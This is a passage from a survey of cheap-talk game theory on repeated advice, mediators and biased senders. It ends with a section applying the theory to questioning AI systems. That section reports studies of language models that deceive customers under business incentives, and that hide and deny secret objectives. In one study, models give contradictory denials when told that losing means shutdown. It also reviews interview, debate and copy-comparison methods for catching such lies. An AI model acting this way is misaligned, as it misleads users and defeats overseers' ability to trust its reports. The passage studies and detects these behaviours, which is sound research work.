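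The best single report conveys the same information as this second quota. But without a quota, the think tank would always recommend reform 2 unless the lawmaker ignored that advice half the time. The larger quota therefore benefits only the think tank, which gets 1.67, as much as it could by committing to a reporting policy. Jain proves that a sender whose payoff does not depend on the state can always get as much as it would with commitment. The lawmaker gains from repetition only if the quotas are closer to the true odds.

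Under a quota, the think tank is indifferent between lying and being honest, because its total payoff depends only on how often it recommends each reform. In the uniform-quadratic model and the example with 100 projects, by contrast, the sender does strictly better by being honest under a quota.

The arrangement also requires the lawmaker to ignore any recommendations of reform 2 beyond the quota, even if it believes them. The lawmaker gains nothing by doing so, since the think tank never sees what it does. Jain's solution concept, uniform equilibrium, allows this behavior because the lawmaker could gain only a negligible amount by breaking the rule at the end of a long block. Kuvalekar and colleagues require the receiver to act in its own interest at every point. Under that requirement, the lawmaker would follow the extra recommendations too, and the quota would no longer restrain the think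 tank. As Jain notes, under this stricter standard a sender whose preferences do not depend on the state gains nothing from repetition.

So the quota works without feedback only if the receiver will follow a rule that occasionally leaves it slightly worse off. An organisation with a fixed procedure might well do this.

If the states are independent, Jain's result gives exactly the payoffs that patient parties can reach. If the states are correlated, the receiver can check the order of messages as well as their frequencies. In one example, the sender has to repeat each odd-numbered message in the next period, and the receiver stops listening if the sender fails to do so. The receiver's average payoff is 7/3, compared with at most 2 from limits on frequencies alone.

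### When the parties can forgive a lie

In the uniform-quadratic model, the threat to ignore a sender who has lied, like the threat to stay silent after a refusal, is hard to believe because carrying it out hurts both parties.

Kivinen and Kuzmics look for equilibria without this weakness. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a situation in which both parties expect to do worse than in some other situation that the same equilibrium allows. In their model, the states are independent, and after each decision each party sees the other's whole strategy for that round, including what the sender would have said in other states. The main theorem and the results for the uniform-quadratic model also hold if the parties see only the actual state, message and action.

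Their main theorem applies if the receiver has a different best action in each state and the parties' interests conflict at least a little. The receiver then cannot get close to the payoff it would have if the sender were fully honest and the receiver were free to use what it learned however it liked. Punishing a lie would require a response that hurts the sender but does the receiver almost no harm, and no such response exists.

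The parties can still do well by compromising. In the uniform-quadratic model, the sender reports the state honestly and the receiver chooses an action slightly above it. At a bias of 1/10, the action has to be just over 0.03 above the state, and the receiver's loss is about 0.001. At a bias of 3/10, the action has to be about 0.07 above the state, and the loss is about 0.005. However large the bias, the receiver can keep its loss below 0.017, about a fifth of the loss under babbling.

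At a bias of 3/10, the receiver could punish a lie by asking the sender to remain honest and matching its action to the reported state, up to a cap of about 0.76. This roughly doubles the sender's usual expected loss, to about 0.11 per decision. The receiver gives up accuracy in high states but no longer has to add 0.07 in other states, so its own loss stays at about 0.005 and it has no reason to forgive early. If the receiver breaks the agreement, the sender withholds information about low states for a while, and the receiver has to choose the sender's ideal action given what it has heard.

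The quota for 100 projects fails this test. If the favourable reports run out early, the receiver has to reject all the remaining projects, although both parties would gain by starting a new block at once. But if the expert expected a new block to start then, it would have no reason to save its favourable reports for good projects.

Kivinen and Kuzmics find a similar compromise for yes-or-no questions when the sender always wants a "yes". If the right answer is "no" two thirds of the time, the receiver can be right in up to five sixths of its decisions. It does this by following the sender's report three quarters of the time and choosing "yes" otherwise. If the parties see only the actual state, message and action, the result holds only under a slightly weaker standard, where they renegotiate only if both gain more than some small amount.

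### Repeated advice in the laboratory

People who talk repeatedly also have to agree on how to share the gains from honesty. Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, tested whether they do. In their experiment, an investment was equally likely to be good or bad. The sender knew which it was and recommended "invest" or "don't", and the receiver then invested fully, partially or not at all. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sender got 1 from full investment, 1/3 from partial investment and 0 from none. The receiver got 1 from investing fully in the good state or not at all in the bad one, and 2/3 from partial investment in either state.

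Without information, the receiver does best with partial investment. If the sender is honest and the receiver makes full use of the reports, the receiver gets 1 on average and the sender gets 1/2. When each round counts three quarters as much as the one before, the threat of babbling is too weak to keep the sender honest. In the bad state, a lie gains the sender 1 at once, while losing the receiver's trust lowers its later payoffs by only 1/2 in total.

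Honesty can be an equilibrium if the receiver responds to "don't" with partial investment. The sender then gets 2/3 on average and the receiver 5/6. A lie gains the sender only 2/3, and the loss of trust lowers its payoff by 1. Wilson and Vespa call the sender's extra payoff in the bad state an information rent.

Participants played 15 such relationships, in sessions of 14 or 16 people. In the last eight, senders with a fixed partner admitted a bad state only 26 percent of the time. Receivers who heard "invest" invested fully 25 percent of the time. Over the whole experiment, senders with fixed partners lied about bad states 11 percentage points less often than senders whose partner changed every round, but the difference was not statistically significant.

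One possible reason was that receivers could tell whether a sender was honest only when the state was bad. So in another version of the experiment, Wilson and Vespa showed receivers after each round what the sender would have said in the other state. Senders admitted a bad state 32 percent of the time, hardly more often than before.

Letting the partners chat about how to play made a much greater difference. Senders then admitted 80 percent of bad states, and receivers invested fully after 83 percent of "invest" messages. Receivers also gave senders the information rent by choosing partial investment after 73 percent of "don't" messages. Partners mentioned the plan with the rent in about three quarters of the conversations, and the plan that gave the receiver everything in at most about one in ten. They clearly mentioned a punishment for breaking the agreement in only 7 percent of the conversations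 about the rent.

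## Preferences under which more talk adds little or nothing

In the uniform-quadratic model, senders who observe different states want different actions, so an extra round or a lottery can separate them. But many advisers want the same action in every state. A salesperson on commission wants the sale whatever the product is worth, and a lawyer wants a favourable ruling whatever the facts are. Longer talk with such advisers often achieves nothing, and sometimes it helps only the receiver.

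### A sender who wants the same thing in every state

In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) study a sender whose payoff depends only on the receiver's action. All the messages this sender uses must give the same payoff. If one gave a higher payoff, the sender would send it in every state, so it would convey nothing.

Talk therefore has no effect when the receiver faces a single yes-or-no choice, because the sender is indifferent between two messages only if they lead to the same chance of a "yes". When the receiver has more than two actions, she can make the sender indifferent between messages by randomising, as the lawmaker did by ignoring half of the think tank's recommendations of reform 2.

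Forges works through an example by Salamanca in which the chance of state A is 2/5 and the receiver has four actions.

| Receiver's action | Sender's payoff in either state | Receiver's payoff in A | Receiver's payoff in B | Best for the receiver if the chance of A is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | below 1/4 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1/4 to 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1/2 to 3/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 | above 3/4 |

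Without talk, the receiver chooses 2, the sender's least favourite action. The sender gets 0 and the receiver 3.6.

With one message, the sender can do better by being vague. In state A it always says "maybe A". In state B it says "maybe A" two thirds of the time and "B" otherwise. After "B", the receiver chooses 1 and the sender gets 2. After "maybe A", the two states are equally likely, so the receiver is indifferent between actions 2 and 3. It chooses 3 with probability 2/3, which again gives the sender 2. The receiver's average payoff is 3.8. (Forges prints 3.93, but the probabilities in the example give 3.8.)

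The sender can't get more than 2 from a single report. To get more, the sender would need the receiver to put the chance of A between 1/2 and 3/4 after every message, but the receiver's beliefs have to average 2/5. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that, in general, a sender of this kind can get a given payoff above its no-talk payoff if and only if some way of disclosing information pays at least that much after every message. If some messages pay more than others, the sender makes the higher-paying ones less informative until the receiver hesitates to act on them.

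### Why more rounds cannot help this sender

In a supplement to *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2020), Lipnowski and Ravid prove that when a sender's preferences do not depend on the state, a longer conversation never gives the sender a payoff that it could not get from one message.

No conversation can give the sender more than 2. Suppose one did. As in every long conversation, lotteries change only the sender's expected payoff and disclosures change only the receiver's belief. Each lottery has at least one outcome that does not lower that payoff, and each disclosure has at least one message that does not raise the chance of A. If the conversation follows these outcomes and messages, the chance of A never rises above 2/5 and the sender always expects more than 2. The receiver must then finally choose an action that pays the sender more than 2. The only such action is 3, which the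 receiver will not choose when the chance of A is 2/5 or less.

The same argument does not show that the receiver's payoff stays the same, and the receiver can gain from more rounds. Even with one message, it can do better than 3.8. Suppose the sender always says "probably A" in state A, while in state B it says "probably A" two ninths of the time and "B" otherwise. After "probably A", the chance of A is 3/4, and the receiver chooses actions 3 and 4 with equal probability. The sender still gets 2 from either message, but the receiver gets 4.33, the most it can get from a single message.

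A second disclosure raises this further:

1. The sender says "B" or "probably A", as before. After "B", the receiver chooses 1.
2. After "probably A", the parties hold a fair lottery. If the talk stops, the receiver chooses 3 and the sender gets 3.
3. If the talk goes on, the sender speaks again. In state A it says "A" eight times out of nine and "probably B" otherwise. In state B it always says "probably B".
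4. After "A", the receiver chooses 4. After "probably B", the chance of A is 1/4, and the receiver chooses evenly between actions 1 and 2. The sender gets 1 either way.

After "probably A", the sender expects (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so it is still indifferent at the start. The receiver's average payoff rises to 4.56 and approaches 4.6 as the parties add more lotteries and disclosures of this kind. The sender's payoff stays at 2.

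In Lipnowski and Ravid's own example, too, only the receiver gains from longer talk. The sender always gets 1, while the receiver's expected loss falls from 1/24 with the best single message to 1/36 when a lottery and a second disclosure follow.

### What a mediator adds

A mediator can help the sender in Salamanca's example. If the sender reports A, the mediator recommends action 3 with probability 3/4 and action 4 with probability 1/4. If the sender reports B, the mediator recommends actions 1 and 3 with equal probability. Either report gives the sender an expected payoff of 2.5, and the receiver is willing to follow every recommendation.

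The sender's payoff from action 4 is only 1. In a conversation, the sender would avoid any message that led to action 4 if another message gave it a higher payoff. With a mediator, the sender has to report before knowing which recommendation will follow.

| Arrangement | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| No talk | 0 | 3.60 |
| One message, Forges's version | 2 | 3.80 |
| One message, best for the receiver | 2 | 4.33 |
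| Two disclosures with a lottery between them | 2 | 4.56 |
| Mediator, best for the sender | 2.5 | 4.10 |
| Sender commits to a disclosure rule | 2.8 | 3.80 |

Forges notes that both parties prefer the mediator to the first one-message equilibrium. But the receiver would do better with the second one-message equilibrium, and better still with a longer conversation.

*The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (2023) gives a test for when a mediator can help this kind of sender. The receiver's belief must be able to move in some direction along which the sender's payoff is first above the best it can get from talk and then, further out, below it. In Salamanca's example, as the chance of A rises from 2/5, the sender's payoff rises to 3 and then drops to 1.

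### How fragile the sender's honesty is

In all these equilibria, the sender is indifferent between messages but must send each one with exactly the right probability in each state. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) points out that the receiver cannot make such a sender strictly prefer an informative plan, because the sender could always get the same payoff by choosing its messages without looking at the state.

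If the sender cares even slightly about the state, an informative plan can become strictly best, but it can also stop being an equilibrium. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) finds that in games with two states, the sender's best equilibrium always survives such a small change in preferences, while some other equilibria do not.

Under the assumptions of *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025), talk of this kind is also inefficient whenever it affects the receiver's action, because some other plan would benefit one party without hurting the other. After "probably A" in the one-message version, for instance, the receiver could always choose 3 instead of sometimes choosing 4. This would leave the receiver's payoff unchanged and raise the sender's, but the sender would then say "probably A" in every state.

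### A sender who always wants more of the same response

Some senders have payoffs that depend on the state, but in every state they want more of the same response. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, study two groups that meet and each choose peace or attack. A "normal" group prefers peace if the other group is likely enough to choose it, while a "bad" group always attacks. Before either group acts, one can send free messages to the other.

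A normal sender wants the receiver to choose peace so that both can live in peace, while a bad sender wants it because a peaceful opponent is easier to attack. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov argue that cheap talk therefore conveys nothing. If two messages led to different chances of peace, every type would send the one with the higher chance. They add that allowing any finite number of extra messages doesn't change this, because every type would still choose the conversation that led to the highest chance of peace.

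For a single message, the core of this argument holds even if the parties randomise. The receiver's response is a probability of choosing peace, and each type strictly prefers a higher one, so no type would mix between messages that led to different probabilities. But this proves only that the response is the same after every message. The messages may still be informative, because if the receiver would choose peace under any of several beliefs, the sender loses nothing by revealing which one is correct.

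With more rounds, the argument has a gap, because a sender may have to choose between a certain response and a gamble. Suppose mutual peace pays each party 1 and mutual attack pays 0. Attacking a peaceful opponent pays the attacker 1/2 and costs the victim 1/2. The receiver is normal, and the sender is bad with probability 1/4. If the parties can hold a joint lottery, the following is an equilibrium:

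1. A bad sender always says "trust me". A normal sender says this a third of the time and otherwise says "let's toss for it".
2. After "trust me", the sender is equally likely to be normal or bad. Normal senders choose peace, and the receiver, who is indifferent, chooses peace with probability 2/3.
3. After "let's toss for it", a fair lottery decides whether both parties choose peace or both attack.

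A normal sender expects a payoff of 1/2 from either message. A bad sender expects 1/3 from "trust me" and 1/4 from the toss, so it avoids the toss. A receiver who hears "let's toss for it" can therefore be sure that the sender is normal, even though both types always want the receiver to choose peace.

The two types differ because a normal sender can adapt to the result of the toss. It matches the receiver's choice of peace or attack, so it minds uncertainty about that choice less if the toss resolves the uncertainty before anyone acts. A bad sender always attacks and cares only about the average chance that the receiver makes peace, which is 2/3 after "trust me" and 1/2 with the toss.

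Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's proof assumes the parties speak in turn, which rules out a joint lottery, but it also does not account for gambles over the receiver's response. They remark that a short reply from the receiver could make free messages informative, which is hard to reconcile with their claim about talk in both directions.

The example shows that information can get through, but everyone, including bad senders, does worse with the toss than in an equilibrium without any messages. In that equilibrium, the receiver and every normal sender choose peace.

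*When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) gives an example in which competing firms have private information about demand and can send public messages before they set prices. Under certain conditions, each firm prefers the same message whatever it knows, so public talk conveys nothing, but a mediator can still convey some information.

### Two actions are too few

Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), in *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk*, allow the sender to prefer different actions in different states. They prove that if the receiver has only two actions, neither a longer conversation nor a mediator can make either party better off than the best single message does.

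With two actions, any plan for talk can be summarized by the probability, in each state, that the receiver chooses the first action. All sender types who prefer that action want this probability to be as high as possible, so they must all get the same one. Types who prefer the second action want it to be as low as possible, so they must also share a single probability. Any talk can therefore reveal at most which action the sender prefers.

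Suppose a bank asks a broker whether to approve a loan. The applicant is equally likely to be any of ten types, and every mistake costs the bank the same amount.

- Suppose the broker wants the bank to approve six kinds, and the bank, if fully informed, would approve four of these six and no others. When the broker recommends approval, the bank does best to agree, because it will be right two thirds of the time. It makes the right decision for eight kinds out of ten, and no mediator can raise this number.
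- Suppose instead that the broker wants the bank to approve nine kinds, and the bank would still approve only four of them. A recommendation to approve is now right less than half the time, so the bank ignores it and rejects everyone. Arieli and colleagues prove that in this case the bank's decision cannot depend on the state at all, even with a mediator.

A mediator can still benefit a third party. In another of their examples, the third party gains only if the receiver makes a mistake that neither the sender nor the receiver wants. A mediator can cause this mistake by garbling reports. The mistake never happens in direct talk, because the sender can always avoid messages that would make it more likely.

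With three actions the result no longer holds. Arieli and colleagues give an example with three equally likely states and three actions arranged in a circle. In each state the sender wants one action and the receiver wants the next one around the circle. Each gets 1 for its preferred action and 0 otherwise. If the receiver learns nothing, each expects 1/3. A mediator who learns the state can recommend the sender's preferred action half the time and the receiver's the other half, which gives each of them 1/2. The receiver follows the recommendation because it cannot tell whether the recommended action is the sender's preferred one or its own.

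Arieli and colleagues prove that every direct conversation gives each party less than 1/2, however long it lasts. Part of the reason is that both must get the same expected payoff. The sender could match the receiver's expected payoff by always pretending that the state is one step further back around the circle. They could therefore both get 1/2 only if the receiver never chose the action that neither wants.

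### A receiver who has information and speaks first

People who ask for advice often know something about the matter already. Ying Chen (2009), in *Communication with Two-sided Asymmetric Information*, shows that under mild conditions a receiver cannot honestly tell the adviser what it knows, although one might expect doing so to improve the advice.

In this model, the receiver privately sees a signal that suggests whether the state is low or high. The receiver then sends a free message to the sender, who knows the exact state and reports afterwards. The sender learns nothing new about the state from this message, but does learn how the receiver is likely to interpret the report.

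Suppose the bias is 1/10, the prior is uniform, and the receiver's signal is high with probability 1/4 + θ/2, as in one of Ying Chen's examples. The best report splits the states at about 0.24 if the sender believes the signal was low, and at about 0.35 if the sender believes it was high. A receiver who expects high states responds to both "low" and "high" with higher actions, so the sender has less need to exaggerate. The table gives the receiver's expected loss.

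| Receiver's actual signal | Receiver claims "low" | Receiver claims "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| High | 0.040 | 0.029 |

Whatever its signal, the receiver wants the sender to believe the signal was high. The split at 0.24 makes the upper interval very long, and a higher split would make the two intervals more equal. The sender would therefore learn nothing from a claim of "high". The mild conditions ensure that the cutoffs do not move up so far that a receiver with a low signal would be worse off.

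Ying Chen's result rules out only full honesty by the receiver. Under restrictive conditions, the receiver can reveal part of what it knows and gain from doing so. A similar problem arises if the receiver knows something about the size of the bias. A receiver who knows the bias is large has a reason to understate it, because a sender who believes it is small gives more informative reports.

Having information can even hurt the receiver. With the same signals and a bias of 0.15, the receiver's loss is 0.0434 in the better of two equilibria that Ying Chen describes. It would be 0.0433 if the sender knew the receiver had no signal.

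### Types must value the same gamble differently

In all these examples, the types who would have to separate want the same thing, so they reveal what they know only if they are indifferent. A sender with a fixed ranking of outcomes assigns each gamble over actions the same value in every state. With two actions, a gamble is just the probability of choosing one of them, so types who prefer the same action rank all gambles the same way. A receiver with a private signal wants the sender to hold the same belief whatever the signal was.

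Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, find that informative talk depends more on how payoffs change with the state than on whether the two parties rank the actions alike. The same is true among the sender's own types, so a lack of different rankings does not explain why more talk adds little. In the two-round conversation at a bias of 1/10, senders at 0.15 and 0.24 both rank the action 0.3 first, 0.1 second and 0.6 last, yet only the sender at 0.24 prefers the gamble between 0.3 and 0.6 to a certain 0.1.

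An extra round can give the sender a positive reason to reveal more only if different types value the same gamble over actions differently. This difference does not guarantee that talk will work, since even a mediator conveys nothing in the uniform-quadratic model when the bias is above 1/2.

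## Questioning a biased AI system over several turns

A customer who asks an airline's chatbot about a refund may be facing what the theory calls a sender. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that generates text. It has access to the customer's file and the refund rules, and the airline may have instructed it to keep costs down. The customer can ask as many questions as they like with almost no effort. Whether the extra questions bring the gains described so far depends on how well such a system fits the theory's assumptions.

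### How well the assumptions fit

In the theory, the sender has a fixed preference over the receiver's decision. With a language model, even a false answer is weak evidence of such a preference. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, notes that a model scores the possible next words and often picks among them at random, so it can give a false answer even when the true one scores higher. Shkolnikov proposes a stricter test for a model that has played a stock trader. If the model made an illegal trade, denying it protects the gains. If it made none, falsely admitting to one brings no advantage. The model shows the kind of preference the theory assumes only if it leans towards the false denial more than the false admission.

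The user also has to know the bias. Suppose a sender always reports the state plus its bias. A user who knows the bias can subtract it and learn the state. A user who thinks the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.12 does best to subtract 0.06, and is then off by 0.06 either way. The uncertainty can be much worse. In *Friend or Foe* (2025), a designer does not know whether an AI system shares the designer's preferences or has exactly the opposite ones. The misaligned system sends each message as often as an aligned one would, so the designer could not detect it by counting its messages.

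A second round helps only if a random draw that neither party controls decides whether the conversation stops. In a chat, the parties cannot make this draw by announcing numbers at the same moment, because the model reads the user's message before it answers. Many chat services also let the user regenerate an answer, so a user could repeat the draw until it allowed another question. An outside source therefore has to make the draw, for example a program that closes the session with a fixed probability.

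Closing the session achieves little if the user can open a new one, paste in the earlier answers and ask the next question. This ends the questioning only if the user must act at once or the service refuses further questions on the same matter. Even then, the gain from a second round would be small.

Within a session, a model can usually read everything that either side has written. But many systems start the next session without that record, and a sender that treats each question as the only one has no reason to save its favourable reports or protect its reputation. To create these incentives, an operator would have to supply the history at the start of each session. A blank memory is useful when the adviser is meant to learn the facts in stages, because the user can show the system one part of a file, ask for a report and only then show the next part. This fails if the model can already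 work out the rest of the file.

Finally, the system must have a stake in the user's decision. A model that answers a question often receives no information about what the user then does. In the experiments below, researchers mostly write the stakes into the model's instructions, as a payoff rule or a business objective.

### Language models in the sender's place

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as senders in the uniform-quadratic model. They told each language model the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and asked for a single message. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12, and each combination of bias and instructions covered 200 states. They then used a statistical procedure to estimate the receiver's best action from the recorded messages and states.

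Under ordinary instructions, the models reported single numbers rather than intervals, usually close to the state plus the bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it, so these reports reveal almost everything about the state. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full revelation), the messages scored 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, while the best single-report equilibrium would score 0.18. These averages exclude one model that often ignored the required format. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

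This behaviour is not an equilibrium, because a sender gains by exaggerating further once the receiver corrects for the bias. The models did not exaggerate further, although some could produce the equilibrium intervals. When the researchers told them how many intervals the best equilibrium has, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did. When given a wrong number, only Gemini 3.5 Flash returned to the correct intervals with any frequency, so the others may have recalled a formula without working out the incentives.

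A second question adds almost nothing when the first answer already reveals the state. The theory's predicted gains from further rounds depend on the sender being vague for strategic reasons, and these models were not. Hasani Balyani and colleagues caution that vagueness would not have helped the models against the receiver in their experiment, so the experiment does not show what the models would do when vagueness helps them.

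Some models lie in longer conversations when given a business motive. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests 18 models as customer-service agents in eight fields, such as airline refunds and health insurance. Each model first answers a neutral question about what the company owes the customer, which makes ignorance an unlikely reason for a later denial. It then receives a private objective that favours the company but does not mention lying, and talks with a simulated customer for up to ten turns. Some models rarely made false claims under this incentive alone, while others did so in several fields. An explicit instruction to deny the customer's claim substantially raised the rate of false claims for most models.

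The simulated customer starts with high, medium or low trust. Trust falls after a detected lie and carries over to later cases, somewhat as in the theory of repeated advice. But the benchmark always uses the same turn limit, so it does not measure whether longer questioning brings out more of the truth.

*The Point of No Return* (2026) uses a game that is even closer to repeated advice. Each month, an adviser paid by commission recommends an investment, and the investor either follows the recommendation or pays for a second opinion. The adviser's reputation carries over from month to month. The study uses the game to find the point in a model's reasoning where the model commits to a deceptive recommendation, not to find how many rounds an investor needs.

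### Three rounds with an adviser who must argue one side

Researchers who study how to supervise AI systems use an arrangement called consultancy. A model has to defend one of two answers, whether or not that answer is true, and a judge hears its case and questions it over several rounds before choosing between the two answers.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had GPT-4o argue that claims about COVID-19 were true or false. Over 448 sessions of three rounds each, human judges' accuracy fell from 61.4 percent before the conversation to 60.0 percent after. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 and questions about little-known developments in science and technology. With one adviser, human accuracy fell from 51.25 to 48.75 percent,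 a change that chance could easily explain.

This is roughly what the theory predicts when the receiver has only two choices and the adviser prefers the same one whatever the truth is. But a receiver in the theory would ignore the adviser, and the judges did not. The breakdown by Rahman and colleagues implies that the share of judges who agreed with the adviser rose from 62 to 84 percent when it defended the truth, and from 39 to 63 percent when it defended a falsehood. Because the adviser was about equally persuasive in both cases, the conversations changed many judges' answers but made the judges no more accurate.

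Neither study compares three rounds with one round. Both compare one adviser with two who argue opposite sides, and accuracy rose with the second adviser, from 63.2 to 70.1 percent in Rahman and colleagues' study and from 41.3 to 57.6 percent in Carro and colleagues'. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) finds that additional turns help more when the judge is weak, but those turns let an opponent criticise an answer and the first debater reply. The benefit comes from a second adviser with opposing interests, which is a different mechanism from a longer conversation with a single adviser.

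### Interviews with models that hide something

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a hidden objective alongside its ordinary task and told it to keep the objective confidential. In one task, it had to book flights with a particular airline even though they were far more expensive. When the researchers later asked whether it had a hidden objective, it never admitted to one. A four-question interview recovered none of the details either.

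They then trained the model on 770 short examples in which it truthfully said whether its previous answer was correct. After this training, a single question identified the sessions with a hidden objective almost perfectly, and the four-question interview recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the task. Starting with a multiple-choice question worked better than starting with an open one, because the model tended to build on an honest first answer. Later questions added detail only if the first answer was honest.

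In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess it. An investigator, itself a language model, chatted with each one over many turns and then made ten guesses. At least one guess was correct in 35.5 percent of runs. Much of this success did not depend on confessions, because a model trained to flatter does so in ordinary replies, where the investigator can see it.

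Some behaviours are easier to detect over several turns. When the investigator could also read summaries of automated multi-turn tests, it detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when it could only chat. Its overall success rate was slightly lower with the summaries, at 30.9 percent, partly because the tests concentrated on a narrow range of situations.

A model's answers to ordinary requests can also reveal a fact that it denies knowing. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained a model to give advice suited to a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender. Asking such a model for advice can therefore reveal more than asking it about the user's gender. In cheap talk, by contrast, the sender's only task is to send messages.

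In *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (2026), 10 of 33 players got a full confession from a suspect played by a language model, after 33.6 turns on average. The study did not assign players to short or long interrogations, so it does not show whether longer questioning made a confession more likely. The confessions are also hard to explain as equilibrium behaviour, since the model's role was to resist and the game did not reward it for honesty. The model probably just failed to follow its instructions.

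In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two GPT-4.1 agents, one of which was allowed to lie. Visitors identified that agent in 56.6 percent of 415 sessions, and those who used all eight questions did no better, at 56.4 percent. Visitors chose when to stop, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking more questions. Those who made a direct accusation were right 50.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for the others.

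The answers contained more information than the visitors used. The deceptive agent hedged more and asked three times as many questions in return, and a simple statistical model using features like these identified it 75.6 percent of the time.

### Follow-up questions and separate copies

In cheap-talk theory, a sender can plan a whole series of answers without effort, so its lies never contradict one another. Where consistent lying is difficult, follow-up questions provide information for a reason unrelated to equilibrium. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early method that asks follow-up questions unrelated to the suspected lie. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) found that answers to follow-up questions reliably distinguish a normal model from one instructed to answer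 incorrectly.

How much a follow-up question reveals depends on the model. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) gives figures for older models instructed to deceive. OpenAI's o1 gave 383 deceptive answers and remained deceptive on the follow-up question in 91 percent of these cases, though about a quarter of those deceptive follow-up answers were inconsistent. A Gemini model gave 544 deceptive answers and remained deceptive in only 7 percent of cases. One more question would have exposed about 3 in 10 of o1's lies and nearly all of Gemini's.

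An inconsistent answer does not prove that a model lied, since the model may have abandoned a correct answer merely because the user objected. *Firm or Fickle?* (2025) tests whether models keep correct answers when challenged. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests detectors of deception, uses thirteen kinds of follow-up question, including direct questions about whether the last answer was truthful and requests that the model commit to what that answer implies.

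With an AI system, an investigator can also copy the conversation and ask each copy something different, which is impossible with a human witness. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) told three models to choose an object from a short list and keep it secret. After some yes-or-no questions, they copied the conversation and asked each copy about a different remaining object. A model that kept to its choice would say "yes" in exactly one copy.

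When nothing was at stake, no model denied every object. When the instructions said that losing the game would lead to shutdown, Qwen-3-235B denied every object in 42 percent of games, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 27 percent, and GPT-4o in none.

Such denials cannot all be honest reports of one fixed choice, but they don't prove that the model had made a choice before the last question. Shkolnikov illustrates this with a model that has to pick a secret number and reply only that it is done. If its replies involve no randomness until the user asks for the number, repeated runs can produce different numbers even though the runs were identical up to that question. Cheap-talk theory assumes that the sender knows the state before the talk begins. This assumption is more suitable for questions about a document the model has read than for questions about its own earlier intentions.

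Comparing copies can also miss a steady bias, though it exposes answers that depend on what each copy is asked. If a model always reports the state plus 0.12, every copy gives the same number.

### Checks against outside evidence

A further question is more useful if the user can check the answer. In *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), one language model, the sender, describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to another, the receiver. The receiver can pay to check some of the statements before it estimates the facts. The ease of checking a statement affected whether senders invented facts, exaggerated or left things out. Models that did well as senders were often weaker as receivers. The sender writes only one message, so any improvement from checking does not come from extra rounds of conversation.

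The customer in the refund benchmark can likewise look up the company's policy. A later turn may then help by producing a specific claim to check, such as a supposed rule about opened packages. But being able to check claims does not always deter lies. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studies trading agents that email each other over a long period on behalf of separate principals. It classifies 12.6 percent of 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims that the recipients could have verified. Misaligned emails became less common as the runs went on. A growing concern for reputation could explain the decline, but the study does not isolate that cause.

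### An experiment that would test the theory

None of these studies tests whether a second round with a random stop makes a biased sender more honest. Hasani Balyani and colleagues come closest to the theory but allow only one message. Their highest bias, 0.12, would be a poor choice for such a test, because conversation could reduce the loss from the best single report by at most about 0.1 percent. For biases up to 1/8, the largest relative gain is at 1/12, where two rounds reduce the loss from 0.0278 to 0.0255, or by about 8 percent.

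At that bias, a program could play the receiver and announce its rules in advance:

1. The program gives a language model the state and asks whether it is above 1/6. If the model says "below", the program chooses 1/12.
2. If the model says "above", the program ends the talk with a known probability and chooses 7/12.
3. Otherwise it asks whether the state is above 5/12 and chooses 7/24 or 17/24.

The theory predicts how a sender that maximises its payoff will respond to different chances of a stop.

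| Chance of a stop after "above" | States with a false first answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.104 to 0.167 | "above" |
| 5/21 | none | none |
| 1 | 0.167 to 0.25 | "below" |

The program itself would have to decide at random whether to stop the conversation, and after a stop it would have to prevent any further questions about that state. The model should have no evidence to show and no record of earlier games. If it answered honestly in all three versions, its honesty would not come from the risk of a stop. If it lied as predicted in the first and last versions but not in the middle one, that risk would be working as Krishna and Morgan describe.

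A second stage could replace the fixed rules with receivers who learn from experience, and measure their losses. Detecting a difference of 0.0023 would take roughly 3,000 conversations of each kind. This is feasible, since Hasani Balyani and colleagues collected more than 39,000 messages.

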